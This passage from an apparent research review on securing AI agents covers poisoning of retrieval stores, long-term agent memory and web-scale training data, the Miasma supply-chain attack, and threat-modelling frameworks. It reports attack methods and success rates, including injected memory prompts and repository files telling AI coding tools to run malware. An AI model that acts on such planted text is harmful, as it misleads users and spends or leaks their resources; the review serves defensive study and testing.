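They then designed an attack for rerankers, which succeeded 72.2% of the time in the same setting and 83.4% with a Qwen model. It changed about 1% of the characters in each planted text to raise the text's rank. The attack required access to the reranker's weights, which an attacker may well have, since many rerankers are public. A simpler version that didn't need the weights succeeded 63.0% of the time. With one planted document instead of five, the full attack still succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

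Unlike Lu's team, Yang and colleagues tested several defences against five planted documents:

| Defence | Success rate of the new attack | Minutes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 72.2% | 3.4 |
| Rewording the question before searching | 63.8% | Not reported |
| RobustRAG | 69.2% | 25.3 |
| TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious groups of passages | 48.0% | 16.8 |

They also tried flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the scores of planted and genuine documents overlapped too much for this to work.

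RobustRAG's guarantee covers only a minority of bad passages, but in the test where it did poorly, an average of about 4.2 of the five passages that reached the model were planted. A fairer test would have had one planted passage among five or ten, and the main results don't include such a test. Even with no attack, the system with this reranker answered correctly only 37.4% of the time under the study's strict scoring, so the model may have had little good evidence to counter the forgeries.

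Graph-based retrieval creates a different obstacle for attackers. Software extracts people, things and relationships from the documents and links them in a knowledge graph. The model then reads parts of the graph, or summaries of them, instead of the original passages. A planted text that connects to nothing else in the graph forms a small cluster that rarely ranks highly.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, get around this by tying the false claim to true facts that the graph already contains. They compared their attack with older ones on three datasets of questions about stories, medicine and general knowledge. These are the average success rates with one target at a time:

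| Retrieval system | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, searching for individual facts | 40.1% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, searching summaries of whole topics | 10.7% | 18.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, searching for individual facts | 33.1% | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, searching summaries of whole topics | 27.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
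| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 61.7% |

Searching topic summaries made every attack less effective, because one planted text has little effect on the summary of a large topic. But a buyer who wants an account number needs an individual fact, so the purchasing agent would mostly use the more vulnerable kind of search.

The attack also worked when Chen and colleagues changed the model that wrote the answers. On LightRAG's search for individual facts, it succeeded 57% to 76% of the time with versions of Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama. Three defences (rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in the documents, and scanning for suspicious commands) lowered the attack's success rates against GraphRAG by at most 0.6 percentage points. The last two were unlikely to help, since KEPo's texts contain false statements and no commands. Chen and colleagues didn't test checks on a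 document's origin or methods that compare independent sources.

### The same forgery in four systems

Korn's main experiment, from May 2026, is the most useful of these studies for choosing a retrieval system. Every test used the full Wikipedia collection, one planted document per question and the same model, and only the way the system gathered and read its evidence changed. Korn tested both the plain false passage and CorruptRAG's more fluent version, which the retriever selected almost every time. The attack columns below cover only the questions that each system answered correctly without an attack.

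| System | How it reads | Correct without an attack | Plain falsehood succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Ten passages together | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | The model searches as often as it likes | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | A separate model reads each passage, then the models debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | The model writes programs to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

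Letting the model search again nearly halved CorruptRAG's success rate. It helped even more against the plain falsehood, which resembles the outdated price lists and typing errors in any company's files. The purchasing agent can already search again, so it has some protection even without an added defence.

The recursive system did best against CorruptRAG, but it took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for ordinary RAG. Korn couldn't tell whether it did best because it reasoned better or because it had more true passages to outweigh the false one. The debate system's figures aren't very informative, because Korn's version failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

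Korn compared the two attacks on questions where the retriever had selected both false passages, to estimate how much of CorruptRAG's advantage came from its wording. For agentic RAG, wording accounted for 30.2 of the 34.5 percentage points, and better retrieval for the other 4.3. Of the agentic system's wrong answers, 63% repeated some of the attacker's language about other sources being out of date, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. A buyer might take this language as a sign that the agent had checked.

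The systems seldom warned the user about a conflict. An automated judge marked agentic RAG as noticing the contradiction and answering correctly on 14.9% of questions, but human checks showed that about half of such verdicts were wrong.

Korn tested no dedicated defences, and the attacker wrote each document without knowing which system would read it. An attacker who tailored the document to a recursive system might do better than 24.4%.

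### Memories from an earlier session

Misleading an agent through a false memory takes one more step than through a document, because the agent must save the claim before it can retrieve and believe it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates these stages and points out that software may summarise or rewrite what it saves. The stored note may therefore have no sentences in common with its source.

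Early work mostly skipped the step in which an agent saves the malicious content. AgentPoison (2024) placed malicious entries directly in an agent's memory or document store, to be retrieved only when a request contained a trigger. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, note that AgentPoison assumed full access to the internals of both the retriever and the model. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary conversation with the agent. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, MINJA's messages got into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. A later paper on medical agents called the test conditions idealised.

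In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned text read in one session could affect an agent in later ones. They planted a single text in something the agent read during its first task, then gave the agent more tasks in new sessions. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used one of five memory systems. In a second round, another model improved the planted text by trying versions of it on practice tasks. In a third, the agent began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory and worked on tasks from several areas.

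| Memory system | Poison saved, first round | Later tasks affected, first round | Later tasks affected, improved text | Later tasks affected, memory already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column most closely matches a purchasing agent that has worked for months, and its figures are low partly because harmless memories compete with the poisoned ones. But these are rates per task, and an agent that handles thousands of orders gives a poisoned memory many chances to work. With Memora, 45.2% of the runs in that round included at least one successful attack.

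The improved text often did more damage in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read it. With Letta, the attack worked in 25.8% of first sessions and 46.3% of later tasks. A security team that planted a test document and checked only the agent's next action could miss most of the problem. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the purchasing agent. A document for setting up a new supplier includes payment details valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to the obsolete account. An attacker can exploit this kind of loss, but it can also happen without an attack.

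Their benchmark has 310 cases, which they ran on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average:

- The agent saved something in 91.1% of cases, and the harmful content survived in memory in 84.2%.
- The agent recalled it during a later, ordinary task in 76.1%.
- The agent acted on it in 53.7%.
- The complete attack, including a recorded effect on an outside service, succeeded in 50.3%.

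The memory systems filtered out little, and the largest drop in attack success came when the model decided whether to use what it had recalled. With GPT-5.5, the complete attack succeeded 41% to 61% of the time, depending on the software and memory system. Without any protection, the same model had resisted every attack in the test of multi-CaMeL. A likely reason is that the multi-CaMeL attacks were instructions hidden in data, which developers train models to ignore, whereas a false supplier preference looks like something an agent should remember. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

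*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on memory succeeded 50.5% of the time on average across two agents, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem. It also notes that agents in general retrieve old entries without verifying where they came from.

Companies have already tried to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies were trying to advertise themselves, but a dishonest bearings supplier could use the same method on a buyer. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants saved the request or changed their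 advice.

### Why deleting the page is not enough

If the purchasing company finds the web page with the false account number, it can block the page or have its owner take it down. But the agent's note is in a different store, is worded differently, and probably has a different hash, so searching for the page's text may not find it.

The agent may also have copied the note's false number into other memories. Suppose it used the number to propose a payment on Monday and then saved a record of the task. On Friday it could retrieve both the original note and Monday's record, which would look like a precedent. In the MemoryDojo tests with the improved text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the agent retrieved any poison included at least one such copy, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original note would leave those copies in memory.

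Asking the agent to clean its own memory works unevenly. In MemSecBench, agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the useful memories in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the rate was 93.3% in one agent program and 24.0% in another. A company that knows when the poison arrived could instead roll the memory back.

Deletion can fail for ordinary documents too. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

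The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the source type, a risk score and whether a user confirmed it, according to TechRadar. Its design would hold back a new memory that contradicts an old one and give extra weight to anything about payments. The source field would let the purchasing company find every note that came from the bad page, provided that notes based on other notes inherit their sources. Without that rule, Monday's payment record would list the agent as its source.

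### How far the results apply to a real company

Planted text can clearly still mislead an agent with no defences or only the common ones. There is much less evidence on whether it can mislead an agent that combines the stronger defences, because these studies seldom tested those defences and never tested them together.

Every study of poisoned documents assumes that the attacker can add a file to the document store, and most assume that the attacker knows what question the user will ask. Both assumptions are plausible for a purchasing agent, since suppliers send it files and can guess what buyers ask. But the company decides which files to index. A supplier who can send invoices in its own name shouldn't be able to add a document about a competitor. None of these experiments gave the retriever signed origins or trust scores to enforce such a rule.

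Korn's full-size test shows that an attacker can get one document retrieved from a store of 2.68 million passages by writing it for a known question. A small store isn't necessarily safer, because it may contain fewer relevant documents to push the forged one out of the top ten results.

The Wikipedia tests may understate the risk for private business facts. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever found a correct passage, and popular subjects on Wikipedia often have several. The purchasing company may have only one contract that states a supplier's terms. A single forgery would then make up half of the relevant evidence, and a method based on majority voting couldn't settle the matter. Models also know many facts about films and history from training, but not a small supplier's account number. Korn also found that questions with short answers tended to be vulnerable in all four systems,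 and an account number is short.

The ToxicRAG and reranker studies used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, and Korn used GPT-5-mini. Stronger models may be better at noticing a suspicious document. An earlier benchmark that Korn cites found Claude-based systems much more resistant than others. The memory results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are a reason not to rely on model strength, but none of the studies described here tested the document attacks on those two models.

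Most published defences are tested against attacks written before the defence existed, so the attackers couldn't have known how it worked. Rerankers looked strong until Yang, Liang and colleagues wrote an attack for them. Improving the planted text also raised its effect on all five memory systems. RAGSentinel held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked, but those attackers couldn't inspect its encoder.

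The studies of poisoned documents counted false answers, not actions. Even if an agent believed a forged document, a rule that the account must match the supplier register would block a payment to a thief. The studies of poisoned memories did count actions, but without such rules in place. The register check also wouldn't catch a false memory that one approved supplier is more reliable than another, or the orders the agent placed because of it.

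### A test of the complete system

A decisive experiment would attack a working purchasing agent that has a current model, a reranker and long-term memory, in a simulated company. The agent's document store would hold realistic business files, with one true document to answer some questions and many to answer others. Researchers would repeat the test with those files mixed into a collection of several million passages. They would fix the questions and false answers in advance, so every attack and defence faced the same ones.

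The defences would include source checks with trust scores, RobustRAG or RAGSentinel, and information-flow control with a supplier register. The researchers would test each one alone and then all together. The attackers would plant one document or five, and some would know every detail of the defence and have a fixed number of attempts to improve their text. For each attempt, the researchers would record whether the agent retrieved the passage, treated it as true, saved it and acted on it. They would also count the legitimate orders that the defences blocked. Halfway through, they would delete the planted documents and run the agent for another 50 sessions to see what planted content it still retrieved from memory.

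The number of attempts matters, because a defence can look perfect in a small test. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 921 failures, the limit is roughly 0.3%, and an attacker who could send 300 forged invoices might still expect one to work. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, researchers would need 30,000 attempts.

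Cost shouldn't prevent a first version. Korn's 12 experiments used 11,052 questions and cost about $464 in model fees and computing, or about 4 cents per question. At that rate, 30,000 attempts would cost about $1,300. A stronger model, longer tasks and attackers who keep rewriting their documents could raise the bill a hundredfold, to $130,000, still less than a twentieth of the cost of training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model.

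## Does a verified origin show that data is safe?

The retriever in the poisoned-document experiments received no signed origins, so attacks on systems that record or verify origins are more informative. Two attacks on web datasets show what a hash check can and cannot detect.

### A changed page and a well-timed edit

Many large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can change the images that later users download. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured what this would cost. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.10% of COYO-700M or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day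 it came out because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers took to collect it.

The team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they sent back only error messages. In a separate test on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of LAION-400M) made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the attack and found none.

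Checking each downloaded image against a stored hash of the original defeats this attack. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (two from the Conceptual Captions series and four from LAION) added hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes isn't enough by itself. FaceScrub and another face dataset already had them, but almost none of the download scripts people used checked them.

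Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the first Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A developer who enforced the hashes would have lost 62% of the images still available.

The other attack exploits the way Wikipedia publishes its text. Developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month at the time of the study. An attacker can edit an article just before the copying software reaches it. Volunteers may reverse the edit soon after, but the false version stays in that copy permanently.

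The software copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. Roughly 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimates don't account for limits on editing, which would make a large attack harder. At a rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one copy, and that many would probably attract attention.

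| | Web page changed after review | Wiki article edited before copying |
|---|---|---|
| Version that the publisher hashed | Clean | Poisoned |
| Version that the developer receives | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| Result of the hash check | Fails | Passes |
| What would help | Checking the hash | Delaying the copy or making its timing unpredictable |

Carlini and colleagues estimated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a single edit at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers reversed about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues reported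 no change to how Wikipedia makes its copies.

### The Miasma worm

In the Miasma software supply-chain attack of June 2026, attackers published malicious software with valid signed records of its origin. The reports on the attack describe no poisoned training data or altered model weights, but it's relevant because publishers of datasets and models are adopting the same kind of record.

The attack began on 1 June with packages that Red Hat, a software company, publishes on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages and more than 90 malicious versions. *Miasma* (2026), a report by the security company Wiz, says the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week. Installing a malicious version ran a program that stole passwords and access keys, then used them to infect more packages.

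Red Hat's own bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), traces the attack to a compromised account on GitHub, where the company keeps the code. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker used it:

1. The attacker created a temporary branch, a separate line of work within a real Red Hat repository, and added a fake release script. Changes to the main branch needed a review, but the temporary branch didn't.
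2. The script requested a short-lived identity token from GitHub, which npm accepts in place of a password.
3. npm checked that the token came from the right organisation and repository, and from a script with the right filename. It didn't check the branch or the contents of the script.
4. npm accepted the packages, and the publishing system automatically produced signed SLSA attestations for them.
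5. The attacker deleted the branch. The nine that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

Some of this is uncertain. BoostSecurity inferred npm's settings from what the attacker was able to publish, and its theory that the attacker stole the login from an employee's computer is unconfirmed. Red Hat was still investigating when it updated its bulletin on 3 June.

The attestations were accurate, as Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out. The trouble came from what people were likely to infer from them:

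| What the attestation proved | What a user might infer | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The package came from a Red Hat repository | Red Hat had approved the code | Someone had used an employee's account without permission |
| A script with the expected filename built it | The usual release process had run | The attacker had written a new script with that name |
| The build used a particular branch | It was the release branch | It was a temporary branch, which the attestation named |
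| The signature was valid | The package was safe to install | The package contained malware |

Microsoft calls the attestations on these first packages authentic and uses "forged" only for those the worm created later, when it spread to other packages.

A user who accepted only packages from the release branch would have rejected the first ones. But the same check would not have stopped an attack three weeks earlier on TanStack, another publisher of JavaScript packages. Attackers planted code in a shared cache that TanStack's real release process later used. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the attestation standard, says the resulting records named the correct repository, script and main branch.

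Some reports said that the TanStack packages met Level 3, SLSA's highest build level. The project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a true Level 3 system would have blocked the poisoned cache. Level 3 probably wouldn't have stopped Miasma, because even a perfectly isolated build system would have built the attacker's code from the temporary branch. SLSA acknowledges that source code or build instructions can be malicious even when the build is isolated.

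### Signed datasets, models and project files

An attacker who took over a dataset publisher's account could add poisoned examples, sign the new version and obtain a record that correctly names the publisher. A developer who checked only the signature would accept the poisoned version. The same attack could work on a model, because the OpenSSF signing format can also rely on a login to an existing account.

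A poisoned dataset might go unnoticed for much longer than Miasma did. Miasma's malicious packages contained a large new program that ran on installation. Wiz reported that only two malicious versions were still available about two hours after the first fake script appeared, although more followed that afternoon. Poisoned training examples don't run anything, so their effects appear only after somebody trains a model, and a backdoor may stay hidden even then.

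Later in the Miasma attack, AI coding tools ran the malicious program themselves. BoostSecurity found that the attacker had added settings files to Red Hat's branches so that an AI coding tool would run the program when a developer opened the project. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a wider wave from 3 to 5 June that targeted three AI coding tools and an ordinary code editor. For one of the tools, the file contained an instruction for the agent to run the program as part of setting up the project. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories on 5 June. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports another wave on 24 June, from a package maintainer's hijacked account.

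An agent that trusted any file from a known repository would have had no reason to refuse these instructions. A safer rule would require separate permissions for supplying a project's code and for running commands on a developer's computer.

### Do agents pay attention to origins?

An accurate label protects an agent only if the model, or the software around it, acts on the label. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' own behaviour by changing only the stated source of a piece of information. In one task, the correct action is to exchange an item, but an added sentence says to cancel the order instead. One version of the prompt labels that sentence trusted and current, and the other labels it untrusted and external.

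The experiment tested five open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 450 tasks, each of which required choosing a tool and filling in two values. Changing the label on the added sentence altered 5.4% of decisions when the sentence conflicted with the correct answer and 1.7% when it supported the correct answer.

A written rule in the prompt, stating which sources the model could rely on, affected the error rate more than the labels did:

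| Added sentence | Errors with the rule | Errors without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, labelled trusted | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| Conflicting, labelled untrusted | 9.5% | 14.9% |

Without the rule, the untrusted label lowered the average error rate by only one percentage point. With the rule, it lowered the rate by 2.7 points, but the rate was still above the 6.7% measured with no added sentence. Some "errors" under the trusted label may be reasonable, since the model had permission to believe that source. The rule's benefit for untrusted sentences also varied widely between models. It cut one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not clearly help a DeepSeek model.

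The researchers also measured how strongly four of the models favoured the correct answer, using the score

v = Σ log(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. A conflicting sentence lowered the score by 2.08 when its label said trusted and by 1.10 when it said untrusted. The models discounted the untrusted sentence by about half, when the rule gave it no authority at all.

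Untrusted information can become more dangerous when good information is missing. In one example, the user asked for two bags on a flight, while an old note listed a preference for four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's statement, it chose four, and when they also removed the old note, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if its lookup in the supplier register failed and it had only the account number on the invoice.

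Liao and colleagues built the tasks around conflicting information, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in real use. The labels were also just text in the prompt, and leading commercial models may follow them better than the models tested. Still, the results favour designs like CaMeL and FIDES, in which ordinary software enforces the labels.

An agent can also make the right decision and give the wrong source for it. Salas (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in *Correct Is Not Governed* with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The model had to choose an action using company records that included drafts, expired exemptions and policies from other departments. Its instructions were to reject such records, and each one was labelled with its status.

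With ordinary retrieval, Phi-4 chose the correct action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that didn't apply. The runs were five scenarios repeated three times each, and all six failures came from the two scenarios where no record settled the matter, so the result is a small demonstration and not a measured error rate.

Wrong citations would undermine the lineage records that a company needs for a recall. For example, the purchasing agent might pay the correct price from the current contract but cite an expired one. If the current contract later turns out to be a forgery, a search for payments based on it will miss this payment.

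Salas also tested two versions with a separate step in which the model judged which records applied. The model made no bad citations when this step ran only on request, and two in 15 runs when it ran every time. These versions used 20% and 37% more model calls than ordinary retrieval, so the extra calls may explain some of the improvement.

Stricter rules can also block decisions they should allow. Salas wrote a rule that blocked a decision if a required type of source was missing, and it worked on the original scenarios. On 30 new synthetic cases, it blocked all 23 that reviewers considered incomplete, but it also blocked the seven they considered complete. A company could have the same problem if it required a signed contract for every order but some of its suppliers used signed price lists instead.

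### What provenance can still do

Supporters of provenance can accept all this, since few of them think a valid signature proves that a file is safe. SLSA describes attestations as evidence that a user must judge against a policy. SLSA's main claim for npm's current records is that they limit who can carry out an attack. Someone who uploads an imitation of a TanStack package can't produce a record showing that it came from TanStack's repository without first getting into the real project. In Patil's small experiment on document stores, provenance checks similarly stopped outsiders but not insiders who held valid keys.

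How much a verified origin helps depends on how hard it is to steal an insider's login. npm's token system was supposed to remove the need for long-lived publishing passwords, which thieves could steal. BoostSecurity quotes the researcher Adnan Khan, who argues that the system made GitHub credentials the new target.

Records also speed up recall and repair. npm has removed the malicious Red Hat versions, but the public log still links their attestations to the branch and commit that produced them, so investigators can separate bad versions from good ones without the attacker's deleted branch. In another of Salas's tests, a company changed a privacy rule after an agent had finished six tasks. Software that had records of which tasks depended on the rule repeated one task per run, while a system without those records repeated all six. Salas had entered the dependencies in advance, so the saving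 depends on complete records.

Other checks can cover some of what a signature leaves out:

- **The source's history.** A user can require evidence that someone reviewed the code, as well as evidence of where the build ran. SLSA now has a separate set of levels for this. The fake Red Hat scripts had no review. A dataset user could similarly give less weight to a new contributor or a domain that has recently changed hands.
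- **Independent approval.** npm has introduced an option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second form of login. BoostSecurity says this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, but projects have to switch it on.
- **Independent copies.** Another organisation can build the same software on its own computers and compare the results. This would expose a poisoned cache, but not malicious code in the source that both organisations used. For a wiki dataset, the equivalent would be a second copy made a day later, after volunteers had reversed most of the vandalism.
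- **Content checks.** Wiz found that the malicious packages didn't match their source code. Dataset publishers could list every addition since the previous version and have someone inspect a sample.

Several signers help only if an attacker can't compromise them together. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each of two keys, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both keys are on the same laptop, the chance is still about 1%.

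### Measuring the effect on attacks

None of these sources compares attack rates with and without provenance. Comparing projects that sign their releases with projects that don't would be misleading, because popular projects may be more likely to sign and also more attractive to attackers.

A registry could get better evidence by introducing a rule in stages. For example, npm could require releases to come from a protected branch, and choose at random which projects had to comply first. It would then compare the number of malicious releases in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

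n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects, where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates of compromise without and with the rule. If the rule cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, each group would need about 47,000 projects. The true number would be higher, because one stolen account can compromise dozens of packages at once, as it did at Red Hat. The registry would also have to check whether attackers had simply moved to projects without the rule.

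Researchers could get an answer for AI agents much sooner by extending the previously proposed test of a complete purchasing agent. They would attack the agent as an outsider, as a thief with a real supplier's login, and as an employee with permission to edit the document store. They would run each attack on a version of the system with no provenance, one that showed source labels to the model, and one in which software enforced the labels. They would also plant errors in some labels, since a company's real records probably contain some.

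## Do layered frameworks match the agents that organisations run?

The purchasing company's threat model has nine rows, each with an asset, a threat, an owner and a control. A complete-looking table can still be a poor guide to the company's risks. A layered framework such as MAESTRO matches the agents that organisations run if it meets four conditions:

- **It finds threats that matter.** Attackers could carry them out, and the harm would be serious.
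- **Its layers correspond to real components and owners.** People can agree which layer a part belongs to and who looks after it.
- **Its controls are practical.** The organisation has the access, staff and contracts to put them in place.
- **It reduces harm.** Organisations that use it have fewer or smaller incidents than they would have had without it.

There is some evidence on the first three conditions and almost none on the fourth.

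### Which threats does a framework find?

In August 2026, *Beyond the Mandate* applied MAESTRO's seven layers to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for purchases made by AI agents. Under AP2, a signed record called a mandate authorises each payment. The signature protects the purchase details from later changes, but it doesn't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that the agent read beforehand. The paper lists 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol.

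To find out whether an older method would have produced the same list, they ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each deployment. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. A different language model then judged how well the scenarios covered the MAESTRO list:

| Kind of threat | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
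| Manipulating what the agent reads or signs | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Posing as someone with authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Compromising software, suppliers or directories | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or confusing transaction records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Leaving gaps in the evidence of who did what | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** | **48** |

STRIDE-GPT at least partly covered two-thirds of the threats on the list. It found no new threats, since all 124 of its scenarios matched at least one already listed. It did best on impersonation and worst on missing evidence, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories.

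The result favours MAESTRO, but the totals overstate its advantage. The list of threats came from MAESTRO, so the comparison measures how much of MAESTRO's output STRIDE-GPT can reproduce, and it leaves out any threat that both methods missed. STRIDE-GPT was also run only once per deployment, and more runs might have found more threats. However, both methods used the same descriptions of AP2's stages and security properties, which may have increased the overlap.

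The 16 misses are less certain than the matches because the researchers checked by hand only the matches that the judging model proposed. Two outside annotators agreed, after settling one dispute, that the 16 were valid threats and didn't duplicate the matched ones. However, some of the 124 scenarios could still cover threats counted as misses.

A longer list is useful only if the extra threats are serious. The researchers scored each threat by averaging a standard severity score with a score for features such as memory and autonomy, then multiplying by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations and not real incidents. For poisoned text that the agent reads before signing, this gives

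(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

which is above the threshold of 7.0 for high severity. Eight of the 48 threats reached that level in at least one deployment, and the researchers developed attacks that covered all eight. They used their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in the listing that checkout may need a higher limit, and a recent change to the agent's prompt makes it accept this excuse. The user then approves a limit of $80, and every signature is valid, as in the Miasma attack.

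These demonstrations are good evidence that MAESTRO can help a team find serious threats. They don't show that STRIDE would have missed those threats, because the published comparison reports coverage by type of threat, not by severity.

### When an attack contradicts the score

Eight independent raters scored a sample of the AP2 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original scores. But raters can agree on a wrong score, and a test on a network-monitoring agent shows how a score can mislead.

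In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built an agent that watches network traffic for attacks and used MAESTRO to identify ten threats to it. They rated each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, then multiplied the ratings. Poisoning the agent's knowledge base scored 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, the joint lowest score, because they rated it hard to exploit.

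They then carried out the attack by adding 20 false entries to a single history file, and concluded that such attacks take little effort. If they had rated ease of exploitation as 3, the threat would have scored 27, tied for the highest. A company that followed the original ranking would have addressed this threat last.

The agent used its history to decide how much traffic to record after an anomaly. With a clean history it chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds. The false entries made it record for much longer, which produced huge files and slowed detection. In a second attack, the researchers replayed a recorded flood of traffic at 10,000 packets per second. Dashboard updates normally arrived every 7 to 8 seconds, but the gap grew to more than 13. (One passage says that the delay grew about 13 times, but others support the smaller figure.)

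The attacks confirmed two of the ten threats, at least on a single computer. The researchers edited the history file directly, so they didn't show how an outsider would reach it. They proposed defences for all seven layers but tested none of them. The case supports MAESTRO as a way to find threats, but it gives no evidence that the recommended controls work.

### Mapping a defence and testing it

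Some frameworks have even less evidence behind them. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose MAAIS, a framework whose seven layers cover infrastructure, data, models, agent execution, accountability, user access and monitoring. To validate it, they listed the layers that should deal with each of 12 attacker tactics from MITRE ATLAS. For example, they assigned data theft to the data and infrastructure layers.

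A mapping exercise can show that a tactic has no defence, because no layer is listed beside it, but it can't show that a listed defence works. The purchasing company could write "data layer" beside "theft of data" even if the data team had switched off its access controls.

A test in use requires a running system, an attack and a measurement that could give an unfavourable result. Zambare and colleagues ran such tests for two threats. To test a defence in the same way, they would have to repeat an attack with the defence switched on and compare the results.

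The MAAIS mapping also has little bearing on provenance. The framework includes provenance and lineage records among its data controls, which improves on MAESTRO's original list. But the mapping assigns the data layer only to tactics for gathering and removing data. None of its 12 rows covers whether lineage records would help against a poisoned document. Arora and Hastings rightly call the exercise preliminary.

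### The agents that companies use

Whether the layers and controls suit real organisations depends partly on which agents those organisations run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use.

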